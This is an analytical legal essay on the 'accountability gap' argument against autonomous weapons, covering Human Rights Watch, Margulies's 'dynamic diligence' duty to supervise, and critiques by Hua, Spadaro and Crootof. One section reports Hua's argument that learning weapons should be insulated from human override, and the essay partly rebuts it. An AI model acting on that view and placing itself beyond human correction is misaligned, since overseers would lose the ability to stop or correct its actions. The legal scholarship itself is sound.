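# Peter Margulies on the "accountability gap" argument against autonomous weapons

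## The argument that no one would be liable

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have been discussing whether to ban such weapons. One argument for a ban is that no person would be liable if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. Supporters of the argument call this the accountability gap. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out the argument at length and concludes that states should prohibit the weapons before anyone deploys them. Peter Margulies, who teaches national security and international law at Roger Williams University, replied that commanders can be liable if the law gives them a continuing duty to supervise.

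Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to find and attack enemy vehicles along a road. The software misclassifies a civilian bus as a military vehicle, and the weapon destroys it, killing everyone on board. The commander meant to hit enemy vehicles, and the programmers had tried to make the system avoid buses. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, forbids attacks on civilians. But a criminal court needs a person to convict, and it is not obvious who that would be.

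The worry began with learning machines in general. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict its behaviour, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow applied this argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) and concluded that sending such machines into battle would be unethical. In their 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a complete ban.

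### Which weapons the argument covers

Human Rights Watch classifies robotic weapons by how much control a human has over them. With a human in the loop, the robot fires only on a human's command. With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot selects targets and fires without any human input. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the human is effectively out of the loop.

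That last addition limits the claim to weapons that nobody is closely watching. If an operator really reviews each strike and can veto it, the weapon falls outside the argument, as Human Rights Watch itself accepts. Some of the difficulty in finding a responsible person therefore comes from the definition.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, though it saw precursors in systems like Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which respond automatically to incoming munitions. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, disagreed. She counts a weapon as autonomous if it can use lethal force on a specific target without a human acting first. By this definition, some were already in service: fire-and-forget missiles in Israel and Britain, and Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and at what target. Human Rights Watch's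 more recent definition, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), is somewhat closer to hers, since it covers systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data rather than on human inputs.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports that no one has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. So everything below about what a court would do is a prediction based on cases about human soldiers and ordinary weapons.

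### What a criminal court needs

A crime has two parts, an act and a state of mind. Lawyers call the state of mind the mental element, and a prosecutor must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness before anyone is guilty. There is some dispute about how demanding this requirement is for war crimes. According to Bo, war crimes in the conduct of hostilities, such as attacking civilians, require direct intent, although she expects cases about autonomous weapons to push the law towards tests of knowledge and risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) puts the threshold at intent, knowledge or recklessness.

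The outcome of some versions of the bus case depends on this difference. Suppose the commander had read test results in which the weapon regularly confused buses with trucks, and launched it anyway on a road that carried both. She had no direct intent, because she did not want to kill the passengers, but she knowingly ran a serious risk of doing so, which is roughly what recklessness means.

A second route to a conviction runs through the chain of command. Command responsibility, which Justice in Conflict traces to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, makes superiors criminally liable for crimes they did not order. It has three elements. The superior must have had effective control of a subordinate who committed a crime. The superior must have known of the crime (actual knowledge) or had reason to know of it (constructive knowledge). And the superior must have failed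 to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The law condemns the commander's failure to carry out this duty.

### Why the criminal law comes up empty

Human Rights Watch goes through the possible defendants, beginning with the weapon itself. The weapon can carry out the act that a war crime requires, but it has no intentions, so the mental element is missing. International tribunals generally try only human beings. Even if a treaty let them try robots, convicting one would be pointless, because a machine can neither suffer from punishment nor learn from it.

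Human Rights Watch says plainly that the person who launched the weapon is guilty if he meant it to kill civilians. In the bus case he did not. If we think of him as a commander whose subordinate went astray, he never ordered this strike and could be charged only with the decision to deploy. That decision is a crime only if, in the circumstances, it amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. If we think of him instead as using a weapon, as a gunner uses a gun, Human Rights Watch reaches the same result, since he is unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. Even if someone did have a guilty mind, it would be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmer both give the machine something like orders and each could blame the other.

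Human Rights Watch applies the same analysis to programmers and manufacturers only in a footnote, which adds that they may know even less than the operator about the situations the weapon will encounter. An engineer who trained the software two years before the attack did not intend to destroy this bus and did not know about the road.

That leaves command responsibility, where Human Rights Watch sees problems at every step. The doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A robot cannot commit one because it cannot have the mental element, so there is no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. Taken strictly, this point would rule out command responsibility, but Human Rights Watch sets it aside and continues its analysis.

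Knowledge is the next obstacle. A commander would have actual knowledge of a coming strike only if the weapon reported its choice of target first. Constructive knowledge is more likely, but the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the commander to have had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Carelessness about finding things out is not enough. Human Rights Watch asks whether a commander whose robot has mistaken a civilian for a fighter is on notice about that robot only, or about every robot running the same software. It also asks whether such a mistake gives warning of a different kind of error, such as misjudging how much civilian harm an attack can justify, and whether the answer depends on how well the commander understands programming. Until these questions are settled, a commander has a plausible defence.

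Even if the commander did know, she cannot punish a robot, so only the duty to prevent remains. A weapon valued for reacting faster than people do may have fired before she could stop it, and it may be built to continue alone if communications fail. Much the same facts undermine effective control, which means a practical ability to prevent or punish, regardless of formal rank. She could have chosen not to deploy the weapon, but Human Rights Watch replies that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it.

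Human Rights Watch considers the gap new because it does not arise with human troops. When a soldier murders civilians and his commander had no warning, the commander is not liable, but the soldier can stand trial. When a robot does the equivalent, there is no soldier to try. Human Rights Watch infers that, until somebody is on notice, a robot could repeat the act while no human had even a duty to stop it.

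### Why suing would fail too

In a civil suit, a plaintiff can win by showing negligence, without proving a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch still expects the families of the bus passengers to lose. It mainly examines US law, reasoning that a claim that fails in such a plaintiff-friendly system is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

A victim who sued would need to bring a long and expensive case in a foreign court, with expert witnesses on software, against a government that may well call the software a state secret. Legal immunities could also block the suit. A federal statute lets people sue the American government for some wrongs, but makes exceptions for policy choices, combat activities and claims that arise abroad. All three exceptions could apply to the bus case. When an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, the combat exception stopped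 the passengers' heirs from suing the United States, and the maker of the air-defence weapon was immune as well. Contractors also have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker hid no danger it knew about. Human Rights Watch cites similar protections in Britain and Canada, and a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice upheld state immunity even in suits over serious violations of international law.

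Without these immunities, the families would still have to prove a defect. American law recognises two main kinds. A manufacturing defect means that the product departed from its design, and courts often infer one from the failure itself, since brakes that work as designed do not fail. But courts cannot infer a malfunction from the fact that a weapon killed civilians, because international humanitarian law permits some incidental civilian deaths in an attack on a military target. Courts also do not seem to have applied manufacturing-defect doctrine to software, which is not a tangible product made on a production line.

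A product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous. One test for this is based on what ordinary consumers expect, and American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for it. The other compares the design's risks with its benefits, taking into account safer alternatives and warnings. Human Rights Watch expects plaintiffs to struggle under this test too, because there would be few comparable weapons to cite, a manufacturer could count the safety of its own side's troops as a benefit, and a warning that the weapon may behave unpredictably would not help anyone.

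The chapter argues persuasively that no one would be liable, but less persuasively that autonomy is the reason. Human sailors fired on Flight 655, and the immunities still barred the claims. If a crewed aircraft had hit the bus, the same statutory exceptions would apply to the families' claims. Only the difficulty of proving a defect has much to do with autonomy.

One civil remedy, a no-fault scheme, avoids nearly all of these problems. Victims need only prove that the weapon harmed them, and the government that used it pays. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in this way, and lawyers have proposed the same for self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea. It doubts that many governments would agree to it, or that the weapons have the social value that justifies such schemes for vaccines. Its main objection is that compensating victims is not the same as holding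 someone accountable, because a scheme that assigns no fault expresses no condemnation and does little to deter. Crootof's later proposal that states should pay for what she calls war torts has to overcome this objection.

### From the gap to a ban

Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault payment because of what it thinks accountability is for. It gives accountability two main purposes, deterrence and retribution. Punishment deters both the offender and others who see him punished. Retribution lets victims know that someone wronged them, and because it names individuals, it spares whole peoples from collective blame. Compensation is also valuable, but it can't replace either. States also have legal duties to prosecute grave breaches under the Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I, and human rights law gives victims a right to an effective remedy, which includes investigation and,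 for the worst violations, prosecution.

The accountability gap is a gap in personal liability. Human Rights Watch concedes that one could "relatively easily" assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon, but then sets state responsibility aside. A reader who thinks it is enough to hold the state responsible will therefore reject the argument.

Human Rights Watch rejects regulation as an alternative to a ban. Some writers would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or only against targets such as mobile nuclear missile launchers. In response, Human Rights Watch cites the history of cluster munitions. Their defenders said that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch argues that once a weapon is in the arsenal, commanders under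 pressure will stretch the rules, and less scrupulous governments or armed groups will get hold of it and ignore them. Each permitted use would also bring back the problem of whom to blame. A preemptive ban, which prohibits a weapon before it is widely used, would avoid that problem. Human Rights Watch recommends that states adopt one through an international treaty and national law.

Human Rights Watch's conclusion is a little more modest than its recommendations. In the conclusion, the accountability gap adds to the moral, legal and technological case for a ban and helps to "bolster the call" for one. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban for other reasons, including human dignity and the danger of an arms race, and it does not say that the gap would be enough without them.

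### Where a critic can push back

The premise that nobody has the required mental element can be denied. It depends on the harm being unforeseeable, which is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's claim, in the same work, that autonomous weapons would have great, perhaps insurmountable, difficulty telling civilians from fighters. If that is so, a commander who sends one down a road with buses on it can readily foresee that it may hit a bus. The reply must be that she foresees a general risk and not this particular strike. That would lead to her acquittal if the court required direct intent, but might well not if it accepted recklessness, and the law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough.

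A critic can also argue that the law does have a way to tie a machine's acts to a commander. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, says that the weapon is a sophisticated tool and that responsibility for it works much as it does for existing smart weapons. He draws a comparison with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, stayed on duty, and took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and the killing of her family. Green was guilty, and the officers who left him in place were also to blame. On this view, a commander who deploys a machine unfit to discriminate is to blame in the same way. The example strongly supports moral blame but gives weaker support for criminal liability, because Schieman counts negligence among the officers' failings and the tribunals have held that negligence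 alone is not enough to convict a superior. It also concerns a man who had given repeated warnings, and the accountability gap is widest before there has been any warning. Margulies tries to turn this kind of blame into a legal duty.

The third premise is that a gap, if there is one, justifies a ban. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose argument Bo sets out to dispute, points out that honest mistakes by human soldiers go unpunished too. If a pilot, rather than a machine, mistook the bus for a troop carrier in good faith, there would be no war crime and nobody to convict. Heller thinks the gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers, and he expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

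This substantially weakens the bus case as an argument for a ban, because autonomy has not removed anyone who would otherwise be liable. It does less to weaken Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. A human pilot who did that would face a war crimes charge, so using the machine does remove a person who could be prosecuted. But Sparrow was imagining machines with something like beliefs and desires, and misidentifying a bus is much closer to the kind of error a faulty classifier would produce.

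Bo accepts that the human gap exists but refuses to treat it as a fixed baseline. She argues that armies call too many errors mistakes when they result from how the whole targeting system is built and run, and that this remains true when the system includes software. She also thinks Heller's comparison is hard to carry out because reliable figures on human targeting errors are lacking and, in practice, people and software make the errors together. She proposes rethinking criminal responsibility to fit how such errors arise, which would narrow the gap for both crewed and uncrewed weapons.

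## Margulies's answer: a continuing duty on commanders

In 2017, two years after *Mind the Gap*, Margulies argued that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful strike without having intended it. He came to the subject from national security law. His RWU Law faculty page lists articles on surveillance and the war on terror and mentions his work for two Afghan detainees.

Margulies made the argument in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*, a 2017 chapter in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, and called his standard dynamic diligence. This report's account of the chapter relies on Hua (2020), who summarises the standard, with page references, in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*. Hua, a lawyer, is not a neutral source because she thinks Margulies asks for too much human control, but she quotes the passages she disputes.

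### The weapon as a subordinate

Human Rights Watch had concluded that commanders would escape command responsibility in most cases, partly because the doctrine requires that a subordinate commit a crime, which a robot cannot do. Margulies still relies on the doctrine. According to Hua, Margulies first formulated dynamic diligence as a form of superior responsibility in which the weapon is the subordinate of whoever deploys it.

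In the bus case, this changes what a prosecutor has to prove. If we treat the commander as the weapon's user, the prosecutor must show her state of mind about the strike itself. Margulies treats her as the weapon's superior, so the prosecutor would look instead at how she supervised it. As a matter of criminal law, his proposal depends on whether a machine can legally be a subordinate, which lawyers dispute.

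Hua sets criminal liability aside and uses the standard to ask how much human intervention the law on precautions requires. As she notes, not every violation of international humanitarian law is an international crime. Commanders could therefore have a legal duty to supervise their weapons without being criminally liable for neglecting it. To answer Human Rights Watch, Margulies needs both the duty and a criminal doctrine that punishes people for neglecting it.

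### What the standard requires

Margulies says that the division of control between human and machine should be "tactical" and "dynamic". According to Hua, this means that the weapon must be able to request human review before it attacks in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians, and that humans must be able to override its machine-learning protocol at any time. The division of control can then change during a mission. For example, a weapon might attack by itself in empty desert but pass the decision to a person when it reaches a town.

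These requirements bear on two of the difficulties that Human Rights Watch raised. It said that a commander would have actual knowledge of a coming strike only if the weapon first reported its choice of target, and a request for review is such a report. It also doubted that a commander could effectively control a weapon that fires faster than she can react or keeps operating alone when communications fail. Margulies's standard would rule out a weapon that keeps operating without communications, because nobody could override it. A weapon that fires too fast is a harder case, because an operator may have a working override but no time to use it.

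The request for review has its own weakness, because something has to trigger it. If the trigger is low confidence in the software's classification, it will fail whenever the software is wrong with high confidence. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, describes how computer scientists got neural networks to classify a stop sign as a yield sign by adding a few white specks to the photograph. A person would ignore the specks, but the network had no background knowledge that shape and colour matter more. A weapon that makes this kind of error about a bus may not request review. A trigger based on location, such as a rule that every strike inside a town needs approval, avoids this problem but wouldn't protect passengers on a bus in the countryside.

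Hua does not mention some other duties one might expect in such a standard: expert staff, outputs that people can interpret, and limits on where and how long the weapon operates. She takes the advice about experts from the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement by legal specialists of how international law applies to cyber operations. It says that mission planners should have technical experts available where feasible. Her summary also omits the regular review of field performance that Margulies requires.

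### Two commanders and one bus

Suppose two commanders send the same weapon down the same road on different days, and each time it destroys a bus. Neither intended to kill civilians, so a court that considered only intent would treat them alike.

The first commander has an officer review the recordings after every mission. In the second week the officer notices that the weapon briefly selected a bus as a target before losing sight of it. The commander has her crew reset the weapon to request approval for any vehicle that does not closely match a known military type. She keeps an operator on the override and stops flying the weapon at the hours when buses usually run. Some weeks later a bus with scaffolding on its roof appears at an unusual hour. The software matches it closely to a rocket launcher, and the weapon fires before the operator can react.

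The second commander has the same recordings but never opens them. He turns off the requests for review because they slow the mission down, and he gives one operator so many weapons to watch that the override is useless in practice.

The second commander is at fault under the two requirements that Hua describes and the need for regular review, and the first probably isn't. The second commander never chose to hit the bus, but he is at fault for how he ran the weapon over several weeks. The first did roughly what anyone could ask of her, and nobody would be convicted for the deaths in her case. Dynamic diligence therefore narrows the accountability gap without closing it. The remaining gap looks a lot like the human one that Heller describes, in which a careful pilot makes an honest mistake and commits no crime.

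A variation on the second commander's case is harder to judge. Suppose he never opened the recordings, but they contained no sign of the error and the operator would have had no time to intervene, so proper supervision would not have saved anyone. If a court convicts him for the deaths, it punishes him for neglect that made no difference to them. If it acquits him, the standard doesn't cover the first failure of a new weapon, where the accountability gap is widest. It is unclear from Hua's summary how Margulies would decide this case.

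### Why he does not require approval of every strike

Existing law already contains a continuing duty to protect civilians, known as the duty of constant care. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. The treaty does not define the phrase, and Hua finds the guidance on it thin. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls the duty a general principle in its commentary. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal. It described the obligation to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. The *Tallinn Manual* is a little more specific, though it concerns cyber operations. Under it, the duty lasts throughout an operation, and commanders must be continuously sensitive to the effects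 of their actions.

On this reading, the commander's duty in the bus case did not end when she launched the weapon. It is much less clear how much human involvement the duty requires. David Akerson argues that replacing human input with autonomy breaches the duty, because the force that owes the care can no longer exercise it. In a 2016 briefing paper for the treaty talks, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed that a human should make a legal judgment before each attack.

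Margulies asks for less than this. He writes that an autonomous weapon must have "the capability for human intervention", but the law would not require anyone to intervene if the weapon could do the job "as well or better". The first of two reasons Hua reports is speed. The duty of constant care requires only what is feasible, and waiting for approval could defeat the purpose of an operation where a fast reaction is crucial, such as shooting down incoming missiles.

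His other reason, which would apply even if there were plenty of time, is that human input might be "an added risk factor" for civilians rather than the protection people usually assume it is. He thinks that whether it makes civilians safer must be "an empirical question". Soldiers get angry and frightened, and they misjudge what they see. Anger and fear don't distort a machine's decisions, so an operator who takes over from it may make things worse.

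Human review can also fail because the operator approves whatever the machine proposes, which adds delay and very little protection. Operators tend to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Hua points out that this can happen wherever machines assist people, and cites a discussion of the *Vincennes*, the ship that shot down Flight 655. She expects learning systems to make the bias worse, because operators will be impressed by the software and unable to see how it reached its answer.

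To settle the question, an army would have to compare civilian deaths in similar operations with and without human approval. Bo's complaint about Heller's argument, that reliable figures on human targeting errors are lacking, applies here too. This makes Margulies's compromise easier to defend, because if nobody yet knows whether human intervention helps, it is sensible to build weapons that allow it and then find out when people should intervene.

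### Hua's case against the override

Hua agrees with Margulies that human approval may not make civilians safer, and she calls his standard a step forward from Roff and Moyes. But she objects that he still insists on an override. She accepts that an override may make sense for simple weapons that follow fixed if-then rules, because a supervisor can see when something is going wrong. She thinks the law might forbid overrides for future weapons that learn.

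Hua starts from AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Because it did not study human games, it found strong moves that human players would not have considered. Hua imagines a weapon that chooses targets in a similarly unfamiliar way. It plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians. The supervisor finds this choice odd and switches to target Y, which looks more lawful because it fits a familiar pattern. But some of the facts differ from the pattern, and the strike on Y kills more civilians. (Hua writes that Y kills "less than ten", apparently a slip, since her argument needs it to kill more.) Since the duty of constant care is meant to spare civilians, Hua concludes that in this situation it would require the army to insulate the weapon from human control.

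A better explanation from the machine might persuade the supervisor to leave X alone, but Hua doubts that this would work in combat. The US Defense Department has funded research on systems that give reasons for their outputs, but she notes that such reasons tend to be simplified and take time to produce and understand. Instead of an override, she adopts a test from the scholar Alan Schuller, under which it must be reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. She adds that designers should make compliance as likely as feasible and test the weapon with different operators to see how people and machine affect each other. Most human control would then come before deployment.

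Her case does expose a tension in Margulies's position. He says the value of human intervention is an empirical question, but he requires the capability to intervene whatever the answer is. If the evidence showed that overrides reliably caused more civilian deaths than they prevented, his own reasoning would seem to favour removing them.

The best reply to Hua can be reconstructed from Margulies's later work, though he did not himself give it to her. In her example, we know from the start that the machine is right, but the supervisor knows only that it has proposed something strange, which machines also do when they are wrong. Margulies describes a medical model that ranked pneumonia patients by how urgently they needed treatment and rated those who also had asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the data only because doctors knew they were in danger and sent them straight to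 intensive care. Researchers discovered the mistake by comparing the model's outputs with its inputs. A hospital that insulated the model from human control, on the grounds that it detected patterns people miss, would have delayed treatment for some of its sickest patients.

So the supervisor's policy has to be judged over all the strange proposals. Say the machine is right about a fraction *p* of them. Each time the supervisor overrides a good proposal, *c* more civilians die, and each time she overrides a bad one, she saves *s*. Overriding them all saves lives on balance if (1 − *p*)*s* is greater than *pc*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is right 90 times out of 100, a mistaken override causes two deaths, and a justified one saves 30 lives. The overrides then cause 180 deaths and save 300 lives, so they are worthwhile even though the machine is usually right. If a justified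 override saves only ten lives, they cause 180 deaths and save 100 lives, and Hua is right. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the weapon and the setting, so the reply leaves this as an empirical question, as Margulies did.

AlphaGo Zero is also a generous comparison. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could test its unusual moves over a huge number of games. An army can run simulations, but it can't replay a real attack to see how many civilians would have died at the other target. This makes it harder to tell whether an unusual choice was brilliant or bad.

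Margulies could also reply on grounds of accountability rather than civilian casualties. The override helps make it plausible that a commander has effective control. If an army removes it, the commander can no longer stop a strike, and a prosecutor can rely only on the decision to deploy. Hua's proposal can do without the override partly because she sets this problem aside. She says that responsibility may be difficult to establish after the event and focuses on preventing violations beforehand. If the weapons she proposes killed fewer civilians, that would be a strong reason to prefer them, but the accountability gap would remain for the deaths that did occur.

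### Later work on cyber operations

Margulies developed the idea of supervision further in his 2020 article, which is about software that acts in computer networks without a person approving each action. Such software can respond to an attack in seconds, but Margulies worries about its flaws. It can be biased, it can make large errors after small changes in its inputs, and people may not be able to understand its results. He proposes four precautions:

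- **Reconnaissance:** The state maps an adversary's network in advance, by espionage if necessary, because there may be no time to do so once an attack begins.
- **Coordination:** The software relies on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor. Often this includes a separate system that keeps watch on the main one.
- **Repairs:** Where feasible, the state helps to fix damage it has caused, for example by supplying a patch to a neutral country.
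- **Review:** Planners regularly check how the software performs in the field.

Most of these would also apply to the bus. The army could study the traffic on the road before launching anything, and it could run a second, differently trained classifier that could stop the first from firing. Margulies counts prompt patching as reducing the harm an attack does because a patch can restore a network, but nothing comparable can be done for the passengers.

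Review is the precaution closest to dynamic diligence, but more accurate models are often harder to review. Margulies explains that people can follow the reasoning of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple factors. Neural networks are often more accurate at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but their reasoning is much harder to follow. A commander may therefore have to choose between a weapon that makes fewer mistakes and one whose mistakes she can understand and correct.

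These precautions apply only where they are feasible, and Margulies expects more to become feasible over time. As a technology spreads, it gets cheaper, and armies have less reason to hold it back for future conflicts or keep it secret. A second classifier that would be unreasonably expensive today could be expected of every careful army in ten years. International humanitarian law already requires feasible precautions in attack, but Margulies acknowledges that existing law has not caught up with autonomous cyber operations and that his criteria describe what the law should become.

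A shorter version of the article is chapter 8 of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book from NATO's cyber defence centre edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). There Margulies calls a process for learning from past uses "an essential precaution" for future ones. He also warns that letting computers choose targets, with little or no human ability to veto the choice in real time, could lead to substantial violations of the law. This is consistent with the override he required in 2017. His faculty page lists nothing on autonomous weapons after the 2020 article, but the page is incomplete, since it omits the 2021 chapter.

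The later work describes good supervision in some detail but has little about who is punished when it is missing. Its precautions are duties of states and their planners, and the state also gets the benefit. A state that can show it took care would get some leeway if its response to an attack did slightly more damage than strict proportionality allows. Margulies does not extend this leeway to a commander's criminal trial, although records of that care could matter there too. In the bus case, logs of regular reviews would help the first commander defend herself, and the second commander's unopened recordings would be evidence against him.

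## Blaming commanders or making states pay

A court could use Margulies's standard to convict a commander only if the law can treat an autonomous weapon as her subordinate. Lawyers disagree about whether command responsibility can extend to such weapons. Rebecca Crootof thinks it should not, and would make the state pay the victims instead.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility presupposes a relationship between people. Additional Protocol I applies it to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control. In its trial of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court listed ten signs of effective control. Several make no sense for a machine, such as whether the superior can promote or discipline subordinates, or represents the ideology they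 follow. Others fit better, because a commander can withdraw a weapon from the battlefield or confine it to one area. But Spadaro points out that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, and nobody suggests ordinary weapons are subordinates.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, defend the analogy between weapons and subordinates for software that attacks computer networks. They argue that an autonomous cyber weapon, like a soldier, is a subordinate because it acts within an organised system of command. The commander gives it orders, monitors it and corrects it, though by technical means. She has effective control if the weapon's design lets her watch it in real time and abort its attack. Control is doubtful for a weapon like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, because the plant's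 network had no internet connection and the operators couldn't reach the worm once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander would not be liable if a weapon pursued a goal of its own outside her orders, so even on their reading the doctrine works worst for the weapons that cause the most concern.

They do have a good answer to the objection that a commander cannot punish a machine. The Rome Statute requires a commander to "repress" crimes, and the judges in *Bemba* read that word to include restraining or holding back. Patching a faulty weapon or removing it from service would meet that definition. Spadaro replies that a commander must also be able to refer a crime to the authorities for prosecution, and no authority can prosecute a weapon.

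The harder problem is the underlying crime, since a machine cannot have the mental element. Spadaro reports that Buchan and Tsagourias try to get round this by comparing the machine to a soldier with an excuse. If a soldier with diminished mental capacity kills a prisoner, a court may be unable to punish him, but his commander can still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing. They infer that the underlying act need only be unlawful. Spadaro thinks this stretches an exception too far, because excuses cover rare failings in people who can normally be guilty, and a machine never can be. Her objection is convincing as a reading of current law, which makes superiors liable for crimes and not for every harmful act.

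The same problem arises when a human subordinate launches the weapon. If the subordinate lacked the state of mind that the crime requires, he committed no crime for which his superior could be held responsible.

### What the commander had to know

The Rome Statute's knowledge standard helps Margulies more than the Yugoslav tribunal's notice test, which Human Rights Watch relied on. The statute's test is whether a commander "should have known", and in an early decision in *Bemba* the judges read this as an active duty to find out. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that commanders could not plead ignorance of the technology or accept a weapon's reports without scrutiny, and that they would have to install available software that improves the weapon's ability to recognise civilian targets.

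In the bus case, the second commander, who never opened the recordings, would probably fail this test. The recordings showed the weapon selecting a bus, and looking at them was an obvious way to find out how it behaved. But his failure matters only if the court accepts that the weapon was his subordinate and that its strike can count as a crime. If Spadaro is right about those elements, the commander cannot be convicted as the weapon's superior, however careless he was.

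### Using the law we have or making new law

Buchan and Tsagourias claim to apply existing law, whereas Margulies, according to Spadaro, proposes a new version of command responsibility that makes room for some form of machine criminality. Spadaro's objections to the present doctrine therefore don't refute him, but they mean a prosecutor could not use his standard today. States would first have to amend the Rome Statute, adopt a new treaty, or change their military manuals and penal codes until customary law followed.

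In a 2021 article on AI weapons, James Kraska maintains that commanders are always directly accountable for how they use such weapons. Spadaro explains that Kraska means accountability in a broad military sense, which includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army can relieve the second commander of his post without proving that he had a guilty mind or that the weapon committed a crime. This is a real consequence that armies can already impose. But it leaves the decision with the institution that deployed the weapon, and it falls well short of the public trial that Human Rights Watch wants for the victims.

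Spadaro also doubts that states should change the doctrine. She thinks the change would introduce a standard of criminal negligence and make whoever was nominally in control liable every time, contrary to the principle that there is no punishment without guilt. This is a serious objection to convicting a commander of killing the passengers merely because the commander was in charge, but a weaker one to convicting the commander of neglect. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to see command responsibility as liability for neglect, and cite a Yugoslav tribunal judgment which held that a commander answers for failing to act, not as though he had committed the crime himself. That judgment still required a subordinate's crime. A new offence of grossly failing to supervise an autonomous weapon would not, and it would enforce Margulies's standard more cleanly than treating the weapon as a soldier.

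Spadaro keeps the doctrine as a guide to what superiors must do. They should train operators to understand the weapon, recognise its malfunctions and switch it off. They should also restrict where and when it operates, obtain reports on its attacks and, if necessary, withdraw it from use until someone has reprogrammed it. This is close to dynamic diligence, and she cites Margulies's chapter for the point that a commander must understand the technology well enough to judge whether its use is lawful.

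In her account, liability still requires a guilty human. After the weapon destroys one bus, the operator and his superior are both on notice. If the operator launches it again with the state of mind that a war crime requires, and it hits another bus, he can be guilty, and so can a superior who failed to stop him. But this may cover few cases. Under the International Criminal Court's general rule, a defendant must have been virtually certain that the result would follow, and someone who launches a weapon that hits a bus once in fifty missions is not virtually certain that it will hit one. A court that accepted recklessness would be more likely to convict.

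### Crootof's case against stretching the criminal law

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) agrees with Human Rights Watch that criminal law has a gap. She sets aside what she calls the easy cases, such as a person who programs a weapon to massacre civilians or recklessly sends one into a city when it cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. In the hard case, nobody acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon still does something that looks like a war crime. She thinks the law is right not to convict anyone for this.

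Crootof says that proposals to extend command responsibility to machines all amount to punishing negligence. This has some precedent. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill enemy wounded. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. But she thinks that making this the international rule would damage the whole system.

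Part of her argument concerns the purpose of criminal law. She borrows the legal scholar John Coffee's formula that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". Negligence depends on whether a precaution's benefits justified its burdens. That test makes sense for a useful but dangerous activity, but little sense for massacres, because no number of them is acceptable.

She also expects the rule to reach far too many people. Soldiers kill civilians by accident at checkpoints, in traffic and with stray warning shots. If every negligent death were a war crime, nearly every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. Limiting the rule to autonomous weapons would not last, in her view, because it is hard to justify convicting an officer for carelessness with an autonomous weapon but not for equally deadly carelessness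 with another weapon. International criminal law took about seventy years to build, and she worries that the rule would weaken the moral authority that gives its convictions value.

These are strong arguments against punishing ordinary carelessness, but they are weaker against an offence that requires gross neglect. Crootof acknowledges that tribunals already apply something like a gross negligence standard to superiors. An offence limited to gross neglect would not cover the first commander, who was careful. Crootof would have no objection to convicting the second commander if he was reckless, meaning that he realised his neglect might kill civilians and accepted the possibility. If he never thought about it, she would leave him to military discipline at most.

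### How war torts would work

Crootof bases her alternative on the history of industrial accidents. Machines injured many strangers whom nobody had meant to hurt, and tort law developed to decide who should bear the cost. She thinks international law needs something similar. In her 2016 scheme, a war tort is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not any person is guilty of a crime.

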